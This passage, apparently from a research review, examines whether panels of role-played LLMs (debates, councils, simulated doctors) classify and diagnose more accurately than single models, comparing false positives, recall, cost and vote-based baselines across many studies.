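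In the first two panels, discussion removed few correct flags relative to the number of wrong ones. In the Qwen panel, it removed about two correct flags for every three wrong ones. On Balanced F1, which Wang and colleagues use as their main score, the Qwen panel scored slightly lower after discussion (72.5) than the union did (73.5).

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and the share of negatives correctly left unflagged. A large gap between the two lowers the score, so a strict classifier can raise it by flagging more, even if its judgment does not improve. This happened on a second test, DeltaBench, a set of 1,226 long reasoning transcripts with faulty or unhelpful sections marked.

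| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b on DeltaBench | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average member alone | 42% | 22% | 54.7 | 0.58 |
| Majority vote | 41% | 19% | 54.0 | 0.64 |
| Union | 62% | 38% | 61.7 | 0.60 |
| Discussion | 64% | 40% | 61.5 | 0.59 |

Discussion raised Balanced F1 by almost seven points over the average panel member but left d′ unchanged. Only the majority vote reduced false positives. It lowered recall by less than two points but had the lowest Balanced F1 in the table.

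Majority voting did badly on Hard2Verify for a different reason. The members often found different faults or cited different steps, so few steps received a majority. With panels of four or five models, the vote's precision was 86% to 93%, but its recall was only 38% to 63%. Voting suits tasks in which every member labels the same item, but it can discard good findings when each member searches a long text and reports the faults it finds.

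### Fewer errors of both kinds

A forerunner of VulTrial improved both precision and recall. In *Multi-role Consensus through LLMs Discussions for Vulnerability Detection*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) had two copies of GPT-3.5 review code, one as a tester and the other as a developer. The tester gave a label and a reason, the developer responded, and they continued for up to five rounds. The tester's last label was used as the final classification.

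In one exchange, the tester flagged code that joined two pieces of text, because it saw no check on their length. The developer pointed out that the code used a function that limits the length, a specific fact the tester could verify, and the tester withdrew the flag.

On a sample with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe segments, average recall with the basic prompt rose from 65% to 75% and precision rose from 56% to 63%. These figures imply that the false-positive rate fell from about 51% to 44%. Missed cases and false positives both became less common, so a shift in the threshold for calling a segment vulnerable cannot explain the change.

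However, the lone tester's precision averaged only 20% on a sample in which 20% of the segments were vulnerable, which is no better than random flagging. Discussion raised it to 23%, so more than three quarters of the flags were still wrong. The discussions also used 484% more tokens. Mao and colleagues did not test whether a lone tester would have improved with a similar amount of extra text.

Extra information may improve classification more dependably. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) describes a system in which a moderator labels each post and can consult a persona from the group that the post concerns. The system builds this persona from Wikipedia pages about the group. For example, a post calling for a return to how things used to be in the American South prompts a search that brings up slavery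 and segregation. The moderator then reconsiders its label using the persona's answer.

The test used 600 short posts about six groups, such as Muslims and women, and most of the hateful posts were implicitly hostile. All methods used Gemini models. The system found 75% of the hateful posts on average, while single prompts found 42% to 59%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of recall (the share of hateful posts found) and the share of harmless posts left unflagged, was 0.86, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless posts. Gajewska and colleagues report that the higher recall did not reduce accuracy on harmless posts.

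This system is more like looking something up than like experts comparing opinions, because the persona brings in facts that the post does not contain. The result therefore provides little evidence about discussion among members who have all read the same text.

Discussion can also make panels more accurate on specialist material. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave three different models the written guidelines that human experts had used for five tasks in finance, law and biomedicine. Each model separately labelled 200 items per task. If the models disagreed on an item, they read one another's labels and reasons and labelled it again, for at most two rounds. The labels after discussion were consistently more accurate than a majority vote on the first-round labels.

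Accuracy alone doesn't show which errors became rarer. These tasks have between 3 and 32 labels, so a wrong answer usually counts as a false positive for one label and a miss for another. One of the finance tasks asks how two names in a sentence are related and includes "no relation" as an option. A breakdown of the errors on that task could have shown whether discussion made the models less likely to report relations that weren't there.

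Near-unanimity was also a poor sign of accuracy. After two rounds, agreement was almost perfect on all five tasks, with fewer than ten items still in dispute, but on one legal task no model working alone had scored above 47.5%. Tseng and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label on that task, whether the label was right or wrong. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more often, but some of the labels they changed had been correct.

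### Cheaper ways to reduce false positives

Giving a model fuller definitions can achieve much of the improvement that designers want from a panel. Chen and colleagues tested each model first with only the names of the delusion types, then with definitions, exclusion rules and short examples. The table shows how well the models identified the delusion types in each transcript.

| Model | Precision, names only | Precision, full prompt | Recall, names only | Recall, full prompt |
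|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 53% | 67% | 85% | 88% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 73% | 89% | 84% |
| Qwen-3 | 60% | 75% | 75% | 73% |

Precision rose by about 14 or 15 points for all three models. Recall fell by three to five points for two of them and rose by three for GPT-OSS. The full prompt makes each call longer but needs no extra calls. However, the same kind of detail made all three models worse at labelling the speakers' emotions, perhaps because the guidelines for emotions were less developed.

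Examples of past mistakes helped Qwen3.5 9B with the White House sentences. Larooij and Graus gave the model five sentences that the short prompt had misclassified, along with their correct labels. Precision fell from 71% to 65%, but recall rose from 46% to 62% and the MCC from 0.444 to 0.486. A single call with these examples had a higher MCC than any of Qwen's three panel versions.

Where labelled data exist, a small trained classifier may do even better. In earlier work on the same sentences, BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers fine-tune for particular tasks, had a precision of 73%, a recall of 71% and an MCC of 0.59. Neither Qwen nor Gemini reached that MCC with any method. The comparison somewhat favours BERT, because its training and test sentences could come from the same documents.

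A single critique is another alternative to a panel. Dunivin and colleagues used a second model call to review the labels on the Apache emails. When the category is rare, a critic that reads only flagged items needs few extra calls. In the running example, it would need 170 for 1,000 items, while asking two more members about every item would need 2,000. Such a critic can't recover any of the 20 missed cases because it never reads them, so the first pass should favour recall.

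The critic must also recognise correct flags. If the critic in Larooij and Graus's step-by-step panel had reviewed only flagged sentences, the panel would have had 71% precision and 38% recall. A single run of the short prompt had the same precision and 46% recall. A narrower instruction might work better. For the Apache emails, a critic could check whether the writer makes a claim about a project, instead of looking for any flaw in the reasoning.

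Some users need only the number of positives, not a correct label for each item. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. When violations are very rare, false positives distort this estimate far more than misses do.

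Dobi and colleagues therefore choose prompts that minimise the false-positive rate while keeping recall above a set level. They can also correct the total with a formula that uses the model's error rates on a sample labelled by people:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the running example, the classifier flags 170 of 1,000 items, and the formula gives (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 10%, which is the true share. The correction doesn't change any individual label, so it doesn't help someone whose post the platform has wrongly flagged. It also depends on good estimates of the two error rates.

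### The changes side by side

The first table compares each panel with a model working alone. When a panel used three copies of one model, the starting figures are the copies' average.

| Task and panel | Precision | Recall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House sentences, Qwen: short prompt, second opinion and tie-break | 71% → 77% | 46% → 40% | 1.33 → 1.41 |
| White House sentences, Qwen: prompt with examples, critic and judge | 54% → 56% | 80% → 46% | 1.45 → 0.95 |
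| White House sentences, Gemini: short prompt, second opinion and tie-break | 55% → 56% | 81% → 79% | 1.51 → 1.49 |
| Delusions: GPT-OSS alone → debate | 78% → 83% | 98% → 84% | 2.70 → 1.89 |
| Delusions: GLM-4.6 alone → debate | 81% → 83% | 90% → 84% | 2.08 → 1.89 |
| Vulnerable code, GPT-4o: mock court | 54% → 53% | 19% → 60% | 0.10 → 0.18 |
| Vulnerable code, GPT-3.5: tester and developer, balanced sample | 56% → 63% | 65% → 75% | 0.36 → 0.85 |
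| Hard2Verify, three copies of gpt-oss-120b: discussion | 85% → 81% | 54% → 79% | 1.59 → 1.89 |
| DeltaBench, three copies of gpt-oss-120b: discussion | 20% → 17% | 42% → 64% | 0.58 → 0.59 |

The second table gives the same figures for methods without discussion.

| Task and method | Precision | Recall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House sentences, Qwen: five past mistakes added to the short prompt | 71% → 65% | 46% → 62% | 1.33 → 1.39 |
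| Delusions: GLM-4.6 alone → vote of three models | 81% → 83% | 90% → 92% | 2.08 → 2.24 |
| Hard2Verify, three copies of gpt-oss-120b: union | 85% → 81% | 54% → 74% | 1.59 → 1.79 |
| DeltaBench, three copies of gpt-oss-120b: majority vote | 20% → 22% | 42% → 41% | 0.58 → 0.64 |

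## Do panels of simulated doctors diagnose better than a single model?

Panels of simulated doctors usually diagnose better than an average single model, but not reliably better than the best single model. Researchers have tested role-played panels in medicine more than in any other field, partly because hospitals already use panels of real doctors, such as the tumour boards that discuss cancer cases.

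Diagnosis is a classification task with many possible labels. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a system tends to diagnose diseases that patients don't have or to miss real ones.

In an early example, *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multiagent Conversations Using Large Language Models* (Ke, Yang and colleagues, 2024), simulated doctors discussed 16 cases that real doctors had misdiagnosed. Because every case began with a wrong diagnosis, the study could test whether discussion corrects errors, but not how often it replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

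### Councils and their best members

*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 written eye cases and grouped them into three councils of four: flagship commercial models, faster commercial models and open models. No member had a specialist role. Each member gave a diagnosis, four alternatives and five next steps, then ranked all four answers without knowing which model had written each. One member, acting as chair, read the answers and rankings and wrote the final answer in the same format. A council made nine model calls per case and a single model made one, so the comparison did not hold computation equal.

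Claude Opus 4.6 graded every answer against a reference written by ophthalmologists. It marked an answer as harmful if following it could hurt the patient, either because the answer recommended something unsafe, such as laser surgery on a weakened cornea, or because it left out something necessary, such as urgent steroids for an inflamed artery that threatens sight.

The published reductions in harm compare each council with the average of its four members. Harm fell from 22.5% to 10.0%, from 31.8% to 16.0% and from 38.5% to 22.0%. The table also shows the best member's result on each measure.

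| Council | Accuracy: average member | Accuracy: best member | Accuracy: council | Harm: average member | Harm: best member | Harm: council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 90.8% | 95% | 95% | 22.5% | 7% | 10% |
| Fast | 86.5% | 95% | 96% | 31.8% | 9% | 16% |
| Open | 83.2% | 92% | 91% | 38.5% | 28% | 22% |

The councils were about as accurate as their best members, but two of the three gave harmful answers more often. Compared with GPT-5.2, the best of the fast models, the fast council avoided harm in one case and introduced it in eight. Only the open council gave harmful answers less often than all its members, and this result depended on the grader. When OpenAI's o4-mini graded the same answers, it rated 36% of the open council's answers harmful, compared with 32% for GLM 4.7, one of its members.

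A user who doesn't know which model is best may still prefer a council to a random choice among its members. Picking the best member after seeing the results slightly overstates its performance, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro gave the fewest harmful answers in their groups no matter which model did the grading, so their lead is unlikely to be luck.

The councils may have lost good advice when combining answers. GPT-5.2 Pro gave a complete treatment plan in 90% of cases and its council in 80%. The chair had to include points of agreement, favour highly ranked answers and limit the final plan to five steps. It could therefore have dropped a necessary step that only the strongest member suggested.

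Misaghi and colleagues also recorded whether each harmful answer contained an unsafe recommendation, an omission or both. An unsafe recommendation resembles a false positive, and an omission resembles a miss. Their percentages imply that 17% of the single models' answers contained a harmful recommendation, compared with 6% of the councils' answers. Harmful omissions fell from 24% to 13%. Both kinds of harm were therefore rarer in the councils' answers than in an average member's, but omissions made up a larger share of the harm that remained, which Misaghi and colleagues describe as a shift towards omission.

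### Choosing specialists for each case

The ophthalmology councils had the same members judge every case, but in *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026), a simulated attending physician chose three specialists for each patient. The system, CAMP, worked through 2,000 hospital records from a medical centre in Boston. It had to pick each patient's one to three correct diagnoses from a list of six to twelve.

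The attending physician judges every diagnosis, then recruits specialists and tells each one which evidence to examine. Each specialist votes to keep or reject each diagnosis, or abstains if it lies outside their field. If the specialists who vote all agree and outnumber those who abstain, their decision stands. If too many abstain, the attending physician's first judgment stands. If those who vote disagree, the attending physician reads their reasons and decides. The specialists never read one another's reasons, so this is not a full discussion.

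In one case, two specialists rejected mastitis, an inflammation of the breast, because the patient had no fever or abscess. An infectious-disease specialist pointed to local redness and swelling. A majority vote would have missed the diagnosis, but the attending physician correctly accepted it, reasoning that fever and abscesses appear only at a later stage.

The table compares CAMP with other methods running on the same three models. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, and the last column gives the tokens used per case with Llama.

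| Method | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-3-27B | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 78.7 | 75.8 | 81.1 | 1,908 |
| Self-consistency, ten samples | 78.9 | 76.4 | 81.0 | 19,079 |
| Majority vote, no roles | 85.8 | 74.0 | 78.2 | 6,252 |
| Critic challenges a first answer | 83.1 | 75.6 | 85.6 | 18,673 |
| Fixed specialists who may revise | 82.8 | 75.5 | 85.3 | 19,721 |
| CAMP | 87.5 | 82.2 | 85.1 | 15,458 |

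CAMP did best on two of the models and about as well as the leading methods on the third. It also beat self-consistency while using fewer tokens, but Lu and colleagues ran every call at temperature 0, a setting at which a model gives almost the same answer each time. Self-consistency's ten samples were therefore nearly identical and had little chance of improving on a single answer.

The majority vote differed from the single model in its instructions as well as its number of voters. The single model listed the diagnoses it accepted, whereas each voter had to keep or remove every candidate and was told to remove any with weak evidence. On Llama, the majority vote scored 7.2 points above the single model, compared with 8.8 for CAMP. Since the voters were nearly identical copies, much of the 7.2-point gain may have come from the instructions. On the other two language models, the majority vote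 scored below the single model, so such instructions don't always help.

With the stronger GPT-5.4, CAMP raised F1 from 90.0 to 91.3. It got the whole set of diagnoses right for 75.65% of patients, compared with 74.65% for the model alone, a difference of 20 patients in 2,000. Lu and colleagues did not run the other methods on GPT-5.4.

Lu and colleagues varied the number of specialists on 200 cases, using Llama. Increasing the number from one to three raised precision from 62.4% to 67.5% and recall from 70.8% to 74.3%. Because recall also rose, the larger panel was not simply accepting fewer diagnoses. Increasing it to seven left precision almost unchanged at 67.6% and lowered recall to 72.3%. They did not test CAMP without its specialist roles, abstentions or arbitrator, so it is unclear which of these helped.

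### A panel that orders its own tests

In most panels, the members read the same text, but Microsoft's MAI-DxO can also gather new evidence. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a few sentences about a patient and must ask questions and order tests before it commits to a diagnosis. One model with access to the case file answers its requests, and another compares its diagnosis with the published one.

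A single model plays all five doctors on the panel:

- Dr. Hypothesis ranks the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship opposes expensive tests that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

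After each discussion, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. Nori and colleagues compared the panel with its underlying model, OpenAI's o3, working alone.

| System | Accuracy | Medical cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a spending limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, with a final panel choosing | 85.5% | $7,184 |

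Without a spending limit, the panel solved about ten more cases than o3 alone. This difference was not statistically significant, but the saving in medical costs was. The version with several panels was significantly more accurate than one run of o3 alone, but Nori and colleagues did not compare it with the best diagnosis from several runs of o3.

One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisoning in the first round and asked the patient about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis. The total cost was $795. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's theorem, members who share one text cannot create new evidence by talking to each other, but this panel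 got new evidence by asking the patient a better question.

It is less clear that the panel needed five doctors to do so. When o3 worked alone, its prompt included instructions to ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis, but not to keep a ranked list of diagnoses, argue against the favourite or consider costs. Since one model already plays every doctor, a single prompt listing the panel's duties might work just as well. Nori and colleagues also did not give the panel and the single model equal computation, because running the models cost only about $0.15 per case, far less than the medical tests.

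The panel helped weaker models more. Across models from several companies, it raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points, and the gains were significant for every model except o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Choosing a better model could raise accuracy even more, since GPT-4o alone scored 49.3%, about 29 points below o3 alone.

Microsoft published a later version of the study in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives the panel's accuracy on the journal cases as 83%, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could consult reference materials. That gap is weak evidence for the value of a panel, because o3 alone had already far outscored the doctors in the 2025 study, who averaged 20% without references. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (ITHome), reports that, according to the study's data, much of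 the improvement came from stronger underlying models and the panel design added to it.

### When one doctor does as well as a team

A fairer single-model baseline would follow the same reasoning steps as the panel. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used such a baseline for treatment plans in *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*. Their four patients each had several conditions whose treatments conflicted. One needed surgery soon after receiving a heart stent, when stopping a blood-thinning drug risked a clot and continuing it risked bleeding.

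GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral-Small-24B each ran in three setups. In the first, a simulated general practitioner wrote a plan directly. In the second, the practitioner first listed the treatment goals and the conflicts between drugs. In the third, the practitioner followed the same steps as in the second and then called in specialists, who discussed each conflict for up to five rounds.

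Wu and colleagues concluded that the practitioner who worked through the steps alone did as well as the team. In the first case, for instance, only Qwen2.5 found the preferred treatment, and it did so with or without specialists. The team did better in the surgical case, where its plans covered 17 of 24 necessary actions when summed across the four models (counting partial matches as half), compared with 12 for the practitioner alone. Four cases are too few to show that the methods are equal, but they show that some of a team's apparent benefit can come from the steps in its prompt.

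A panel also uses more computation, which can improve an answer even if the simulated doctors never communicate. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Consilium* that medical panels usually have more model calls, longer inputs, different prompts and often a supervisor, so a better result does not show that discussion caused the improvement. They cite a benchmark of clinical systems in which panels and other multi-step designs were moderately more accurate than single models but used more than ten times as many tokens and took more than twice as long.

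They kept 190 of the 300 published cases in their own benchmark for the final test. Each of eight models gave separate opinions in several specialist roles chosen for the case, then reviewed and combined them into a joint report. A grading model, calibrated against doctors' ratings, scored the joint reports higher than the main specialist's first opinion on all five measures that applied to both. The joint reports also drew on extra opinions and rounds of revision, so this comparison has the problem that Bokov and colleagues describe. A comparison with one simulated doctor who revised the report as many times would help separate the effect of discussion from that of extra work.

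### Auditing the discussions

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined how panel members reached agreement, which a panel's final accuracy doesn't show. They ran 14,400 discussions, testing six designs of medical panel on six sets of questions, some with medical images. They used four models for the text questions and four for those with images. The panels did better than the same model working alone in some combinations, but many did worse when the single model was already strong.

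To find out why, Zhu and colleagues read a sample of transcripts and defined ten kinds of failure. They then had a model check every discussion for these failures. The table shows some of the results.

| Failure | Discussions affected |
|---|---|
| Members repeat their first views instead of rechecking the evidence | 98.4% |
| A specialist does not use specialist knowledge | 42.7% |
| The decision gives one role too much authority | 28.8% |
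| A member states a fact or describes an image without support | 16.6% |
| A wrong majority suppresses a correct minority | 5.1% |

In one discussion, a member chose the right option at first but mistook a label in a photograph of a specimen for a surgical clamp. The panel then built on this mistake instead of checking the photograph again. Undue authority also became more common, rising from 35% at the first attempt to combine the members' views to 69% at the third. Harder cases take longer to settle, which may explain part of the rise.

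Repeating a view is not always an error, since a panel member with the right answer may have no reason to change it. The automatic checker also reported too many failures. Medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 reported failures they reviewed, but found only six failures among 200 items the checker cleared.

The 5.1% figure is the most relevant to a panel's value, because in those discussions a member had the correct answer and the panel rejected it. Judging whether the panels did more harm than good would also require the share of discussions in which a correct minority persuaded the others. The audit counted only failures, so it does not provide that share.

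### Finding disease in healthy patients

Most of these studies included only ill patients, so they cannot measure how often a panel diagnoses disease in healthy people. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that their cases included no healthy patients or harmless complaints, so they could not calculate a false-positive rate. The ophthalmology cases also all involved a specific eye disorder.

Testing a panel only on patients with a serious disease doesn't show how often it would raise false alarms. Suppose a hospital used a panel to screen 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had a serious disease, and it correctly diagnosed 82 of those 100. If it also diagnosed a serious disease in 5% of the other 900, it would raise 45 false alarms, and 65% of its serious diagnoses would be correct. If it did so in 30% of them, it would raise 270 false alarms, and only 23% of its serious diagnoses would be correct. Its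 accuracy on the 100 ill patients would be 82% in both cases.

The *Science* study added more typical emergency cases, on which the panel scored 80% and the doctors 47%, according to Microsoft AI. These cases make the test more like ordinary practice, but overall accuracy still doesn't show how many of the errors were diagnoses of a disease the patient did not have.

MAI-DxO's lower spending on tests is indirect evidence that it would cause fewer false alarms, since doctors who order fewer unnecessary tests find fewer chance abnormalities. But when a requested test was not part of the original case, the model with access to the case file generated a result consistent with the rest of it. Such results may contain fewer misleading abnormalities than real ones, so the simulation could understate the harm of testing too much.

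CAMP comes closer to measuring false positives, because it could accept diagnoses that the patient did not have. Its higher precision with three specialists shows that it rejected more of them. But the wrong options came from other patients' records, and some were easy to rule out. The list for one unconscious patient with a large brain haemorrhage included vestibular migraine, a cause of dizziness. A panel that rejects such options might still overdiagnose a mild infection in a patient with ambiguous symptoms.

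Overdiagnosis strictly means finding a real condition that would never have caused the patient trouble, such as a very slow-growing tumour. Such a diagnosis would be correct according to a reference label based on the patient's records, so none of these comparisons could detect overdiagnosis, however accurate the labels were.

Specialists can also cause overtreatment when each one adds something from their own field. In an early version of their system, Wu and colleagues convened the whole team at the start, had each specialist propose a plan and merged the plans. Any specialist could add a drug, as in a vote where one flag is enough. The merged plan often included unnecessary or duplicate drugs, which increased the risk of harmful interactions. Wu and colleagues changed the system so that the general practitioner called in specialists only to resolve particular conflicts.

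## Is it the discussion that helps, or only the extra samples?

Extra samples explain most of the advantage that panels have over single models. A panel of three members that runs for two rounds makes six model calls, but researchers often compare it with a single call. If the panel does better, the cause could be the discussion, or it could be that a vote over several attempts is more accurate than one attempt.

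Huang and colleagues raised this objection in 2023. They repeated an experiment by Du and colleagues, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answered school mathematics problems and then debated for two rounds. Accuracy rose from 76.7% for a single answer to 83.0% after the debate. But the debate used nine responses per problem. A majority vote over nine separate responses scored 88.2%, and a vote over only three scored 82.5%.

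Matching the number of responses still leaves the panel with more computation, because its members also read one another's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of separate samples that would use as many tokens as a panel with K members and T rounds, counting the first-round labels as round one:

samples = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

Here r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample, and each panel member reads only the others' latest answers. With a 600-token prompt and 150-token answers, r is 0.2. A fair comparison for a panel of three with two rounds would then be a vote over about seven samples, and for a panel of six with five rounds, a vote over 54.

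### Splitting the gain

A panel's gain over a single run has two parts:

debate − single run = (vote − single run) + (debate − vote)

A panel's improvement over a single model can be split into the gain from repeated sampling, measured by a vote without discussion, and any further gain from discussion. The vote requires no extra model calls if it uses the answers that members gave before the discussion.

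Choi and colleagues gave seven tests to five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and to five copies of Llama-3.1-8B. Across the 14 pairs of model and test, a single run averaged 67.0%, a vote of the five first-round answers 74.7%, and the panel 71.5% after two rounds of debate. Sampling and voting therefore added 7.6 points to the score of a single run, and discussion then lowered it by 3.1, for a net gain of 4.5.

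| Tests | Single run | Vote of five | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and school mathematics (4 pairs) | 78.9% | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| The other five tests (10 pairs) | 62.3% | 67.6% | 67.5% |
| All 14 pairs | 67.0% | 74.7% | 71.5% |

Nearly all of the loss came from the two mathematics tests. On the 100 arithmetic questions, Qwen's copies got 99 right by voting and 76 by debating. On the other tests, debate and voting scored about the same, which is close to what the martingale theorem predicts when models only count each other's answers. The experiments are therefore better evidence that discussion adds nothing than that it generally does harm.

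The usual comparison, between debate and a single run, can be misleading. On school mathematics, a single run of Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, scored 75.7%, the vote 94.3% and the debate 94.0%. Without the vote's score, the 18-point gain over a single run would seem to come from debate.

Debate among role-played experts scored slightly higher than a vote on one test and much lower on another. When panel members played roles such as doctor, psychologist and programmer, debate scored 84.2% on professional medicine questions and the vote scored 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. On school mathematics, a panel that included a mathematician, a lawyer and an economist scored 80.3% after debate and 93.7% by vote.

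The scoring method can reverse such comparisons. Choi and colleagues found that an earlier scoring method sometimes missed the answer in a model's reply. With that method, debate beat the vote on school mathematics by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told every member to state its answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some early reports of gains from debate may therefore reflect answers that were easier to find rather than more accurate.

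### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined how often published results depend on the choice of baseline. The audit covers 516 multi-agent setups from nine studies, including one by Choi and colleagues. Five of the studies report both a greedy baseline, a single pass in which the model always picks the most likely next word, and a sampled baseline, usually a vote over several answers. These five allow 318 paired comparisons.

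The multi-agent system beat the greedy pass in 123 of the 318 comparisons, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat the sampled baseline. Only about 15 of those 53 advantages over the greedy pass had been larger than chance variation would readily explain.

Across 474 comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average and did no better than the baseline in 74% of cases. These comparisons come from eight studies, in which the multi-agent systems averaged between 0.7 and 7.3 points below the baseline. In a ninth study they averaged 2.0 points above it, but that study contributed only two comparisons, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi read from plots of accuracy against computation.

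Multi-agent systems had the smallest losses in the fairest comparisons, which held some resource equal, such as the number of reasoning tokens. They trailed by 1.2 points on average in those studies, compared with 5.1 points against sampled baselines. In one such study, by Tran and Kiela, debate scored 0.2 points higher overall than a single model with the same allowance of reasoning tokens, but only because of the results at the smallest allowance, 100 tokens. With larger allowances, debate trailed by 1.4 points.

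Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts a setup as showing no benefit from discussion if a baseline did at least as well as the panel and used no more resources. A setup counts as showing a benefit only if the panel beat a baseline that had at least as many resources available. By this rule, 356 of the 516 setups showed no benefit and 51 showed one. The other 109 beat only baselines with fewer resources, so their results are inconclusive.

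The audit provides little evidence about labelling because nearly all of its tests involve mathematics, programming or questions with a known answer. In the one clear labelling task, from Choi and colleagues' experiments, models choose which of two texts is more helpful or less harmful. This task accounts for two of the 516 setups. Debate averaged 51.0% on it and the vote 49.2%, while guessing would score 50%. The audit also compares only accuracy, not false positives or missed cases.

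The nine studies also do not represent the whole field. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did not select them through a systematic review, and six of them are themselves sceptical audits. One study supplied 180 of the 516 setups. Many setups were teams with a central coordinator or programs that design a workflow automatically, rather than panels. These other designs do not account for the result, though, because the average loss was still 3.5 points in the 237 comparisons where members debated as equals.

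### Shared and split evidence

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an experiment in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated the same 250 hard general-knowledge questions, and counted every token. After three rounds, the copies scored 56.7%, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote over 16 separate samples scored 58.1% with about 14,000 tokens per question. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval excludes any advantage for debate larger than 3.5 points.

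Stopping the panel after the first round and taking a vote would have used 78% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The content of the messages also made little difference. Members scored 55.0% when they read messages about other questions instead.

Discussion did make the members agree more, including when they were wrong. After the debate, all five copies gave the same wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate samples. A user who took unanimity as a sign of reliability would have been misled far more often after a debate.

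This experiment tested discussion where it can help least, because members who read the same text can't give one another new evidence. Discussion is more promising when each member sees only part of the evidence, because members can share facts through messages that they can't share through votes. Extra votes don't help if each member's own part points to the wrong label.

The earlier experiment with four candidates tested this idea. Every copy saw the same four criteria favouring a wrong candidate, but only two of the six favouring the right one. The full results compare discussion with voting.

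| Setup | Right candidate chosen |
|---|---|
| Vote of five copies, no discussion | 7.7% |
| Vote of 30 samples, no discussion | 1.0% |
| Discussion among five copies | 18.2% |
| The same, with messages from unrelated cases | 24.8% |
| Random guessing | 25% |
| One copy that sees all the evidence | 92.5% |

The discussion beat the 30 samples by 17 points while using about as many tokens. But members did even better when they received messages from unrelated cases, so the discussion may have helped by making them doubt their first choice rather than by giving them new facts. Giving one copy of the model all the evidence was far more accurate and used about 3% of the tokens. Splitting evidence among members therefore makes sense only when one model can't read it all, perhaps because it is too long or partly confidential.

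### Revising alone

Panel members can also reconsider an item without discussing it. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared three kinds of revision over three rounds, using ten copies of a small model. In the first, each copy read the other nine copies' answers. In the second, it read answers to unrelated problems. In the third, which they call self-correction, it reread only its own previous answer. Each setup ended with a vote over the ten final answers.

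One test, GSM-Hard, consists of school mathematics problems with large, unusual numbers. The other, MMLU-Hard, covers subjects such as college physics, formal logic and accounting. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test and model | One answer | Discussion | Unrelated messages | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
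| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Revising alone beat discussion in every row, although neither gap for Llama was statistically significant. Discussion also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

On GSM-Hard, Qwen's panel members improved slightly more when they never saw a colleague's answer than when they did, as the last two columns show. With discussion, accuracy more than doubled, and members corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers and abandoned only 6.9% of their right ones after reading the others' answers. A count of corrective and harmful revisions therefore does not show that the discussion caused them.

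The benefit of reviewing an answer may depend on the first prompt, which limited panel members to four lines of reasoning. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became less accurate when they reviewed their own answers. A longer first answer can sometimes replace the panel. On MMLU-Hard, one copy of Qwen allowed to reason at length and check its work scored 66.7% using 619 tokens, while discussion scored 60.7% using 17,401. On GSM-Hard, however, the longer answer scored only 43.5%, well below discussion.

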